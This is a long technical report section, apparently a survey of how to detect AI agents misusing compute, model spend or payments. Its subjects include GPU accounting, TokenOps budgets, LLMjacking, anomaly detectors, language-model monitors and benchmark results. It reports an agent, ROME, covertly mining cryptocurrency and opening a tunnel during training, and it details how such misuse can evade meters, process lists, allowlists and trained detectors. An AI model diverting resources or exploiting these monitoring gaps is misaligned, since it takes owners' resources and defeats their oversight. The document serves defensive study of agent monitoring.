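A difference of 12 hours can have an innocent cause. For example, 120 short jobs would account for it if each kept a GPU busy for six minutes of preparation before the scheduler started its clock. A breakdown by GPU and time helps tell the cases apart. Preparation would appear as short bursts just before jobs. If a program had run on two free GPUs from midnight to six, the breakdown would show two solid blocks.

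### When the diversion is inside a job

Now suppose that an agent mines for 12 GPU-hours on GPUs the scheduler has assigned to its own job.

| | Mining on free GPUs | Mining inside a job |
|---|---|---|
| Available GPU-hours | 240 | 240 |
| Recorded for jobs | 200 | 200, of which 12 went to mining |
| Measured as idle | 28 | 40 |
| Unexplained difference | 12 | 0 |

The accounts still balance in the second case because the scheduler records which job had the GPU but not what the job did with it. ROME's cryptocurrency mining may well have been an example, since the agent acted during ordinary training episodes.

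GPU utilization is also a poor guide to misuse. In training like ROME's, most attempts finish quickly but a few run much longer, leaving many GPUs with little to do until those finish. The GPUs that update the model also have to wait for enough completed attempts. ROME's developers built software that shortens these gaps by moving GPUs between running attempts and updating the model, so the load on each GPU rises and falls even on a normal day. A miner that ran only in the gaps would look like more efficient use of the GPUs.

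### Output, power, processes and traffic

Other checks can look for the missing work or for signs of the mining program. Except for the firewall alerts in the ROME case, the assessments below are based on how each check works, not on measured detection rates.

Useful output per GPU-hour is the most direct check on a job that mines cryptocurrency during its own allocation. Suppose the company's jobs use 200 GPU-hours a day and normally complete 100 training steps per GPU-hour, or 20,000 steps a day. If 12 of those GPU-hours go to mining, the jobs complete only 18,800 steps. That shortfall of 1,200 is unremarkable for a single day if daily output normally has a standard deviation of 5%, or 1,000 steps. But if the agent mines for 12 GPU-hours every day, the expected cumulative shortfall reaches three standard deviations of cumulative output in about a week. A cumulative-sum test can check for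 such a leak continuously.

Comparing a job's speed with a baseline works best for repetitive jobs. A new dataset or a larger model can slow each step for legitimate reasons, and the monitor then needs a new baseline. It also needs a count of completed work that the agent can't inflate, for example from a separate program that tests saved copies of the model. A cryptocurrency miner that runs only when the job leaves the hardware idle may not reduce the job's output at all.

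Power draw is a good way to tell whether a free GPU is really idle. Suppose a GPU draws 400 watts when busy and 60 when idle. A meter on each GPU would clearly show the 12 hidden hours. A single meter for all ten would show about 86 kilowatt-hours instead of 82, which is easy to miss if the jobs' own consumption varies by a few per cent. Power draw is much less useful for detecting mining inside a job, because training and mining can both work a GPU hard. The GPU's built-in sensor also reports through software on the machine, so an intruder with administrator rights may be able to falsify the reading. A meter on the power supply avoids this problem, but someone renting a cloud server seldom has access to one.

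Process lists, which show the programs running on a machine, are quick to check, but attackers can easily disguise programs in them. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate break-ins, includes a machine on which the attacker has disguised a miner as a routine save by Redis, a common database program, and forged the miner's timestamp. On another test machine, the attacker cleared the login log and set up three ways for the intrusion to survive a restart. The researchers built these machines as exercises, so they don't show how often miners use such disguises. A list that also shows which programs are using a GPU is more helpful, since a database has no obvious need for a GPU to save its data.

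Monitoring network traffic has the best record here because it exposed ROME. A miner usually has to contact other computers to receive work and submit results, and a firewall outside the machine can detect the connection whichever program opened it. However, encryption or a tunnel can hide what the connection carries, and diverted work that needs no outside contact produces no suspicious traffic.

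Checking only the agent's recorded tool calls is weaker. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses a rule that lists the hosts an agent's tools may contact. The rule could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination. It would have missed a tunnel opened inside a typed system command, and GPU use that did not go through a tool. A list of permitted hosts can also allow too much. The same paper describes OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a software repository they were allowed to download from. The list would not have flagged those messages, but a rule that allowed agents only to read from the repository could have flagged them.

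### Charging model fees to a run

When agents use a model billed by the token, the provider owns the GPUs and the customer sees only a bill. A monthly total arrives too late to stop a task that is overspending and doesn't show which task ran up the charges. Microsoft has published TokenOps, a system that counts the cost of each run while it is in progress. A run is one task from its first model call to its last, including calls made by any sub-agents.

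*cost of a run = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)*

A task with ten successive steps and five sub-agents at each step makes 50 model calls. Most gateways count spending by API key, so they can't total a run that uses several keys or separate two runs that share one. TokenOps attaches the same identifier to every call in a run. Code around the model client compares the run's spending with its budget before each call and records the actual cost afterwards.

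TokenOps uses ten fixed policies, not a language model, to choose its response. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, it limits the length of the answer or halts the run. If the agent keeps repeating an action with the same result, TokenOps first inserts a correction and then halts the run. After a halt, it blocks all further calls until an operator resumes the run.

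An early version let a run spend twice its limit because a research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes, and each kept its own count. With a $2 limit on the run, each agent could spend $2. Khan's catalogue includes the same kind of delegation failure. Microsoft moved the count to a shared ledger, but by default each process still reads a local copy and updates the ledger just after a call, so two agents can briefly work from old figures. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip.

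In 27 trials, the average run cost $0.014 with TokenOps and $0.068 without any controls. The number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These are small trials, and comparing TokenOps with no controls doesn't show that it is better than a simpler limit. Finishing within the cap doesn't mean the answer was right. Microsoft has not yet reported how often TokenOps halts a run that should have continued.

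Like other spending limits, TokenOps can't show whether the spending served the principal's purpose. It also can't count calls that bypass its code, though the provider still bills for them. If the shop's recorded runs add up to $35 and the provider bills $95 for the same period, the remaining $60 doesn't belong to any of those runs.

### Stolen access to models

Such a charge may come from LLMjacking, in which an attacker uses someone else's model through a stolen key or an unprotected server, and the owner pays. The targets include companies' AI gateways because these give access to paid accounts. Many people also run models on their own servers with a program called Ollama. The security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers, in more than 130 countries, that anyone on the internet could reach.

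Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (July 2026) describes three operators who, between March and May, used the company's decoy servers as the model behind their own tools. Two ran automated programs for finding ways into computer systems. The third ran OpenAI's Codex agent with instructions designed to suppress its refusals.

In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an agent that the security company Symantec had caught in the same way. Its operators mistook a decoy for an unprotected model and sent it the agent's complete instructions. The agent was to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, looking for new targets, stealing databases and credentials, and installing cryptocurrency miners. A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a string, which was a script for installing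 mining software.

Both investigations detected attackers by their use of a service that had no legitimate users. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for model servers, attempts with stolen keys or probes for configuration files, so the figure is not a count of thefts. It also doesn't show how quickly the owner of a working server would notice a thief among its normal users.

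If a working gateway issues the run identifiers, a request without a valid one would be the clearest warning. The content of a request can also be a warning. The request Symantec captured included about 74 tool definitions, including tools for scanning the internet and controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). An agent that labels photographs would not need these tools, but an attacker could give them harmless names.

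Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes how thieves also target privately run models for their computing power. The owner has no provider bill to check, and the GPU-hour balance doesn't reveal the theft because the scheduler counts the whole model server as one authorised job. The owner has to compare the number of tokens the server has processed with the number requested in recorded runs.

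### Tying allowances to hardware capacity

Budgets for compute can also start from what the hardware is able to do. PunkGo, the system with the tamper-evident log that Zhang presented in *Right to History*, gives agents allowances in units it calls energy. At regular intervals, it creates new energy and divides it according to fixed shares:

*energy created = hardware capacity × length of the interval*

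*an agent's portion = energy created × its share ÷ the sum of all shares*

If A has one share and B has three, B receives 75% of the energy. PunkGo reserves the budget for each action in advance, as Khan's library does. In one test, an agent had 100 units and each change to a file used 15. The agent made six changes, and PunkGo blocked the seventh because only ten units were left.

However, PunkGo reads the capacity from a configuration file and does not yet measure it. If an owner used this method for the ten GPUs and one of them failed, the agents would still receive allowances for 240 GPU-hours a day, although only 216 were available.

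PunkGo charges 25 units for each program an agent reports running, plus one unit for every full 256 bytes of output the agent reports, regardless of how long the program runs. It therefore charges 26 units for a miner that runs for 12 hours and prints 256 bytes, the same as for a program that prints as much in one second. To limit GPU time, PunkGo would have to base its charges on a meter that the agent can't alter.

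## Learning normal behaviour and flagging departures from it

Most of the checks described so far compare an agent's actions with rules a person has written, such as a limit, a mandate or a list of permitted tools. An anomaly detector compares them with earlier runs, so it can flag behaviour that no rule covers. Dorothy Denning set out the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which assumes that people who misuse a computer system tend to use it in unusual ways. In her design, software keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour and reports departures from it.

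An anomaly detector for agents gives each new run a score that grows with its distance from recorded legitimate runs, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

### Scoring a purchase

Suppose the shop has records of 100 legitimate purchases by worker A. A simple detector looks at the payee, amount, time, order of tool calls and credential of each new purchase. For each of these features, it works out what share of the earlier purchases had the same value, and gives points for rarity:

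*points = log₂(1 ÷ share), rounded down*

A value found in more than half of the earlier purchases gets no points, one found in 20% gets 2, and one found in 5% gets 4. The detector treats a new value as if it had appeared in 1% of the earlier purchases, so it gets 6.

The table shows scores for three new purchases. The rush order is a legitimate $240 purchase from a new seller at 8 p.m. In the crude theft, someone uses the owner's card to send $180 to a stranger at 3 a.m. In the redirected payment, a hidden line on a seller's page makes A send $180 to a thief's account during an otherwise normal purchase.

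| Unusual value (share of earlier purchases) | Rush order | Crude theft | Redirected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee (20%) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Amount over $200 (10%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside working hours (5%) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Payment without reading the licence (3%) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Card other than A's (never seen) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **17** | **2** |

If 99 of the 100 earlier purchases scored 8 or less, the owner might set the alarm to trigger above 8. The detector would then catch the crude theft, but it would also flag the rush order and miss the redirected payment. An alarm at 2 points would catch the redirected payment, but it would also flag every purchase from a new seller, which is one in five purchases. The coverage rule avoids this trade-off because the redirected payment's payee differs from the one the owner authorised.

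Trained detectors have a similar weakness and can miss attacks that change very little in the record of a run, such as a single wrong account number. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) reports a detector that caught 37% of attacks that changed only what the agent sent to a tool, compared with 87% of attacks that also falsified the tool's reply.

### Four ways to describe normal runs

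**Provenance templates.** *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns which tool calls normally lead to which others. The detector needs only the gateway's record of the calls, their results and their order, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. It arranges the tools in levels, and tools on the same level may run in any order. It splits each run into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred.

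Liu and colleagues tried this with TraceAegis on a simulated procurement agent for a car manufacturer. The agent looks up an item's category, finds the right budget band and purchasing route, and then submits the request. TraceAegis flags a run that calls the tools in an unfamiliar sequence. If the sequence is familiar, it checks the run's details against the learned conditions, so it could flag an expensive item sent through the route for cheap ones.

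**Automata with guards.** An automaton is a set of states with permitted steps between them. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, which is designed for agents with one narrow job and builds an automaton from verified legitimate runs. Each state consists of the latest tool used and up to three tools before it. In Dang's example, a customer-service agent normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. If an injected instruction makes it send an email straight after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call because no earlier run contained that step. Dang traces the approach to work by Forrest and colleagues, who recognised normal program behaviour by short sequences of requests to the operating system.

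Praetor also checks the arguments of each call:

- A number must fall within the range seen before, widened by 5% at each end. If A's earlier payments ranged from $100 to $200, Praetor would allow $95 to $210.
- A value from a fixed set, such as an approved payee, must match one seen before.
- A piece of free text must be close in meaning to earlier ones. Praetor measures this with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning.

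The text check is the weakest, because attackers got past it in 18% of attempts by substituting synonyms. Dang therefore requires exact matches for sensitive arguments such as file paths. With exact matching on payees, Praetor would block the redirected payment, but also the rush order and every other purchase from a new seller.

Praetor allows a call only if both the step and the arguments fit, rather than calculating an overall score. This makes it suitable for blocking calls before they take effect. But it discards states with fewer than three recorded onward steps, so it could block a legitimate task that the agent performs only occasionally.

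**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on legitimate runs, it rebuilds similar runs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the error can serve as an anomaly score. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, compresses an agent's sequence of steps into 128 numbers. The network also learns whether the steps suit the task, and training minimises a combined error:

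*total error = task-match error + 0.5 × reconstruction error*

The task-match error is large if a task lies closer to another task's run than to its own. This helps detect steps that are sensible in themselves but don't fit the task, such as searching for new apps while changing a customer's phone plan.

Because 128 numbers can't preserve all the detail of a long run, the reconstruction error rises even when every step is valid. Advani found more false alarms on runs of more than ten steps, a length that a purchasing agent comparing a dozen sellers could easily exceed.

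**Distance from normal patterns.** *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns a whole run into a graph. Each point is a step, labelled with the agent's role, the tool and the outcome, and each line connects two steps where one followed the other, delegated to it or supplied it with data. One neural network summarises the steps and another summarises their connections. Skynet joins the two summaries into one list of numbers and groups the legitimate runs into 150 normal patterns.

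*score = squared distance to the nearest normal pattern*

The threshold is the score that fewer than 1% of the legitimate training runs exceed. Skynet can score a run after each step or only once it has finished.

Using many patterns matters because legitimate work varies. Worker A's shopping and worker B's training jobs are both normal but have little in common, and their average would resemble neither. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues replaced the 150 patterns with a single one, Skynet caught about a third fewer anomalies. Even with all 150, it was worse at detecting prompt injection hidden in material the agent reads than at detecting other anomalies, because those runs looked most like ordinary work.

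### Which detectors need examples of attacks

In principle, a detector that learns only from legitimate runs needs no knowledge of particular attacks. Published designs differ in how closely they follow this approach.

| Detector | What it learns from | Knowledge of bad behaviour it uses |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Normal tool-call records | None to build the profile |
| Praetor | Verified normal tool calls | A list of sensitive arguments |
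| Trajectory Guard | Good runs and their tasks | Artificial bad runs, to set the threshold |
| Skynet | Normal runs as graphs | Artificial violations, during training |
| Zavrak's detector | Normal and attacked runs | Labelled attacks |

Trajectory Guard's network trains only on good runs, but Advani chose the alarm threshold that worked best on a mixture of good and bad ones. GPT-5 made the bad runs by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs. The threshold may be too high if a real thief's runs differ less from normal than these do.

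Skynet's training includes altered copies of legitimate runs but no real attacks. Each copy breaks one normal pattern, for example by giving an agent another agent's role, taking data from the wrong source, dropping a handover or extending a loop. Zhang, Yu and colleagues chose these patterns because known attacks and failures tend to break them. Training this way means Skynet can flag an attack nobody has recorded, but its designers' knowledge of earlier attacks influenced what it learned to detect.

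Zavrak's detector needs labelled attacks throughout. Zavrak also tried training a network on legitimate runs before giving it labels, but this had no reliable advantage over using labels from the start. The network still relied on labelled attacks for its final decisions, so the experiment didn't test whether learning from legitimate runs alone is useful.

Published comparisons of these methods can be misleading. Zavrak's comparison lists TraceAegis as needing labels, but Liu and colleagues build its profile from normal runs. It also lists Trajectory Guard as a set of rules, although Advani trains a neural network for it.

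### Language models as monitors

A language model can judge a run without a local record of normal behaviour because it already has a general idea of what a task should involve. Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has it judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) explain in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that the model receives the tool names and arguments but not the results. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't reach the monitor directly. But when an agent pays a seller, the monitor also can't check which bank account the seller's page originally gave, so it may not recognise a redirected payment.

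AlignmentCheck flags a run if it flags any step, so long runs bring more false alarms, just as frequent balance checks do.

Long runs cause a different problem for a monitor that reads everything at once. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, tested this on simulated bank transfers. The agent had to read a user's emails, work out how much she owed her friends, and pay them. The monitor saw the agent's tool calls and their results but not its private reasoning, and rated how suspicious each run was from 1 to 5.

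The study covered four kinds of violation:

| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong payee | One letter of the payee's email address is different |
| Wrong person for a role | A file names Jake as the logistics lead, but the agent pays Olivia |
| Split payment | Three transfers of $3,100 replace a prohibited one of $9,500 |
| Broken restriction | The agent uses the dining budget when it may pay only for the resort |

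Yang and colleagues added irrelevant email and file searches to make runs of six lengths, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They placed the violation at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 runs for each combination of length and position. Each run with a violation had a matching run without it. They tested seven models from Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families.

Their main measure was the suspicion gap:

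*gap = average score of bad runs − average score of good runs*

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an ordinary monitor, the gap between its scores for good and bad runs fell to about zero in runs of over 50,000 tokens. The monitor still rated bad runs as suspicious, but it had begun to rate good runs as suspicious too.

Yang and colleagues then split the work between two models. One read the whole record and wrote a ledger, a short list of relevant facts such as who was supposed to receive money and who did. The other saw only this list and gave the score. With the ledger, the gap for records over 50,000 tokens was more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

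The ledger also avoided refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to assess every split-payment run of up to 40,000 tokens, and at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it took the question as a request for help with money laundering. It did not refuse a neutral request to extract facts from a log, but the neutral wording sometimes caused the scoring model to miss the significance of split payments. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the harder tasks with a ledger.

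The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the ledger itself. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying which facts the model should collect. The ordinary monitor had one general prompt, which included the statement that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious. A fairer test would give both monitors the same description of what to look for.

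This ledger is also much less reliable than the budget ledgers described earlier. If the model leaves out a transfer, the judge has no record of it. Ordinary software can compare payees and add up split payments exactly from the bank's record, so the shop would need a language model only for questions of meaning, such as who counts as the logistics lead.

### When normal behaviour changes

A profile of normal behaviour becomes outdated as the work changes, which engineers call drift. If the shop gives agent A a new tool for negotiating prices, Praetor blocks the first call because no earlier run contains it. If a person approves the call, the software adds it to the profile at the next scheduled update. Requiring approval prevents the agent from widening its own permissions, but a hurried reviewer could permanently allow an attacker's step.

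When a run uses unfamiliar tools, a scoring detector may give an inaccurate score instead of visibly declining to score it. Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls that use a tool seen in training. Among detectors trained on labelled runs, one that used tool names did better than one that used only general behaviour when coverage was high, but worse when coverage was below about 50%, because it had never learned to interpret the inputs that new tools produced. Hiding tool names at random during training largely solved this. In a second set of runs, the switch in ranking between the two detectors did not appear consistently.

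New tasks can also shift the scores, even when the tools stay the same. If A starts buying video as well as photographs, larger payments and longer searches become normal. Abbasi and colleagues found that alarm thresholds did not carry over between sets of tasks, even for AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either set. They recommend checking a threshold on the organisation's own traffic before relying on its alarms.

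Updating the agent's language model can change every run at once, for example if the new model compares more sellers before buying. The owner can repeat past tasks with the new model in a test environment and adjust the profile before switching. If the operator instead updates the detector by replacing the model that produces Praetor's embeddings, the stored text limits become meaningless, and Praetor has to process all the earlier runs again.

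The baseline may also contain abuse from the start. Suppose 60 of the shop's 100 "legitimate" purchases included a payment to a thief's account. The simple detector would give that payee no points, so the thefts would look normal. Adding more good runs would not remove such a pattern from TraceAegis, because new data can add relations between tools but not remove them. Praetor would probably discard a pattern that occurred only once or twice but keep a frequent one. Dang assumes that the training runs are clean and excludes deliberate contamination from Praetor's guarantees.

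The shop can reduce this risk by building the baseline only from runs in which every charge matched an authorisation. That would exclude the payments to the thief, but not abuse that leaves the payments correct, such as mining cryptocurrency inside an approved computing job.

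## How well detectors find attacks they were not built for

A detector that catches most attacks and seldom flags legitimate work can still raise mostly false alarms, because few sessions are attacks. The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers:

*share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *d* is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags, and *f* is the detector's false-alarm rate.

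Suppose attackers hijack one session in 10,000, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million sessions, 100 are hijacked, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate sessions, so there are about 111 false alarms for each true one.

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. In the example, catching every hijacked session would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to only 1.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

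### Reviewers and automatic blocking

A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would get about 101 alarms a day from this detector, roughly one of them real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take a reviewer more than eight hours. If the reviewer costs $40 an hour, the company spends about $370 for each hijacked session it finds. That is worth paying if a hijacking typically costs $12,000, but not if it costs $180. A reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss the real one.

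Human review is too expensive for very small payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured a median payment of $0.007 in real agent traffic and estimates that one review costs 143 times that amount.

If the gateway blocks every flagged session automatically, it stops about 100 legitimate sessions a day. Blocking individual tool calls can be worse. With a 1% false-alarm rate per call and independent errors, a legitimate session of 20 calls has an 18% chance of being interrupted. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10% of legitimate traffic, together sent 47% of it to review.

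*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative. The formula shows why waiting for more evidence can help. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the session, and the two make independent errors, the chance of a hijacking rises from 0.9% to 45%. But two detectors that both react to an unfamiliar seller do not make independent errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

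### Tests with realistic attack rates

Published tests of agent detectors contain a far higher share of attacks than a company would normally see. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Trajectory Guard, Skynet and Zavrak's detector. Bad runs made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, and no evaluation varied that share. Only Praetor's evaluation included attackers who adapted to the detector.

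Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial agent runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. They trained several detectors that each read different information. Before testing, they set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data. They also tested AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor, with its own decision rule and two models.

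The ranking score in the table, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random hijacked run higher than a random legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The last column assumes that 2% of sessions are hijacked.

| Detector | Ranking score | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as length of run | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% |
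| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Full text of each step | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% |

One detector with a high ranking score, 0.879, still raises about 12 false alarms for each true one when 2% of sessions are hijacked. That attack rate is probably high for ordinary business. If one session in 10,000 were hijacked, about one in 2,500 of the detector's alarms would be real.

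The result also depends on how closely the legitimate runs resemble attacks. AgentDrift includes hard negatives, which are legitimate runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 39% of these but only 12% of ordinary runs. At a 2% attack rate, 12% of its alarms would be real attacks if all legitimate runs were ordinary, but only 4% if all were hard negatives. A developer can therefore triple this figure by testing the same detector on easier legitimate runs.

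### New tools and longer messages

New tools change which detector ranks runs best, and they also cause false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names during testing to simulate a company replacing those tools. When all the names were hidden, the false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector that used tool counts and from 4.5% to 74% for the detector that used tool order. The tool-order detector's ranking score also fell, from 0.936 to 0.674. The detector that used only general behaviour was unaffected.

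Hiding some tool names during training, the remedy mentioned earlier, kept the order-based detector's false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%, although its ranking score fell to 0.794. But handling new tool names doesn't solve every threshold problem. Another detector converted each step into an embedding, so it treated a new tool name like any other text. When Abbasi and colleagues withheld one kind of task from its training, its false-alarm rate on that kind rose from 0.1% to 5–11% for medical, coding and web tasks. When they withheld banking tasks, it caught only 35% of the attacks in them.

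An attacker may also be able to hide from these detectors by writing longer messages. In AgentDrift, tool results tended to be shorter in attacked runs, and the trained detectors had learned to rely on this. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected message. The detector that used tool counts then caught 3% of attacks instead of 77%, and the one that used the order of tools caught none. They changed only the recorded runs, so they don't know whether the longer messages would still have fooled the agents.

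### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues tested the trained detectors on attacks from a different source, AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five language models. The test set contained 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 legitimate ones. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on tasks left out of training.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
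|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and order of tools | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector's performance fell to roughly chance when it was tested on the other benchmark. At its original threshold, the detector that used tool counts flagged 22.4% of legitimate runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The control column shows that the detectors could have learned to recognise AgentDojo's attacks if they had been trained on similar ones.

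The near-perfect text detector had learned quirks of how AgentDrift was written. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training runs but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. Similarly, five fixed phrases from AgentDojo's attacks appeared in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in no legitimate run. A simple search for those phrases scores 0.998, but a real attacker has no reason to use them.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. It judges whether each action serves the user's request, which may be closer to what defines an attack. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may overstate its performance. With Llama, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of legitimate ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about 10% of its alarms would be real. With Claude, that share would be 32%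 on AgentDojo but 5% on AgentDrift.

The tests don't show why the trained detectors failed, because AgentDojo differs from AgentDrift in its tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijacked run. One older model also produced 81% of the hijacked runs, and Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction.

### Reading the content of tool calls

Zavrak examined which parts of the gateway's record most help a trained detector. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 legitimate and 3,797 attacked sessions. One version of the detector used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its reply, and another used embeddings of the arguments and replies.

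Content mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. A neural network that represented each session as a graph of linked calls scored 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. With content, a network without the graph scored 0.896, and an older method that combines many decision trees did best, at 0.975. A gateway that doesn't record arguments and replies, perhaps for privacy, would lose most of the information these detectors use.

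Zavrak also compared splitting the sessions into training and test data at random with splitting them by task, so that every test task was new. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both sets, so the detector can learn which tools belong to that task instead of what an attack looks like. With metadata, one detector scored 0.898 on the random split but 0.640 on the split by task. With content, the score fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

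These results may still be too optimistic for a new workplace. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the legitimate ones came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that one model's writing. On ATBench, a second dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score was 0.784. The best detector on RAS-Eval flagged 7% of legitimate sessions. If it performed equally well elsewhere and 2% of sessions were attacked, about one alarm in five would be real.

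### Tests on financial tasks

Financial records show who moved what, but attacks in them can still be hard to verify. *TxBench* (Abdelaziz and Ali, 2026) examined 1,850 smart-contract transactions that two public databases cite as attacks, checking whether each had taken value from someone else and whether independent evidence tied it to the reported incident. Only 1,012 passed both checks. *TxBench* paired these with legitimate transactions of similar complexity, because attacks are too easy to recognise among random ones. More than half of the attacks used over a million units of computation, compared with 1% of random transactions.

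Four language models with no training for the task judged 193 of these transactions, 91 of them attacks. They caught between 4% and 43% of the attacks and flagged 2–6% of the legitimate transactions. The best model caught about half of the attacks that exploited a flaw in a contract. No model caught any of the 14 attacks that used a stolen key.

More capable models than these small, inexpensive ones might recognise more contract flaws, but detecting most stolen-key attacks requires information from outside the transaction, such as a list of transfers the owner authorised. Of the 166 stolen-key attacks in the whole benchmark, 121 are plain transfers, which look the same whether the owner or a thief signed them. Abdelaziz and Ali had also replaced the account addresses with placeholders, so the models couldn't look up who owned them.

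Trained detectors can do better when the suspicious pattern is visible in the data. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, asked detectors to judge 900 trades in simulated markets, half of which belonged to one of five kinds of market manipulation. The scores combine the share of manipulative trades caught with the share of alarms that were real:

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical method | 89.2% |
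| Fixed rules | 70.0% |
| Four language models | 60.6–70.9% |

Logistic regression beat the language models by 18.4 to 28.6 percentage points when Luo and colleagues compared them on the same trades. It had the advantage of learning from 900 labelled trades showing the same five kinds of manipulation, while the language models had seen no examples. The test therefore shows that a trained detector needing little compute can be good at recognising the kinds of manipulation it was trained on, but it does not measure how well the detector would recognise a new kind.

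The language models also relied on hints that a real trader would not supply. Replacing account names that revealed the trader's role with neutral ones lowered their scores by 8 to 18 points. In a separate test, Claude Fable judged whether trading orders broke the rules. It wrongly accepted 8 of 128 forbidden orders when it saw only the facts, but 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. Telling it to explicitly check the rules reduced the number to 2.

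*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled loans, insurance claims, payments and other financial work in a sandbox. An attack counted as successful only if it led to an action or reply that met a predefined condition for a violation. The success rate of the 856 attacks ranged from 6.7% to 50.0% across ten language models. These models are older than the ones in ReguSim, so current agents may do better.

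Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, language models that screen an agent's input for attacks:

| Guard model | Attacks flagged | Legitimate cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22% | 12% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged legitimate cases more often than attacks, so an alarm from it is slight evidence that a case is legitimate. An alarm from either of the other two models roughly doubles the odds that a case is an attack, which is far too little to justify blocking if attacks are rare. General safety training did not prepare these models to recognise an improper loan or insurance claim.

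### Fixed checks or learned detectors

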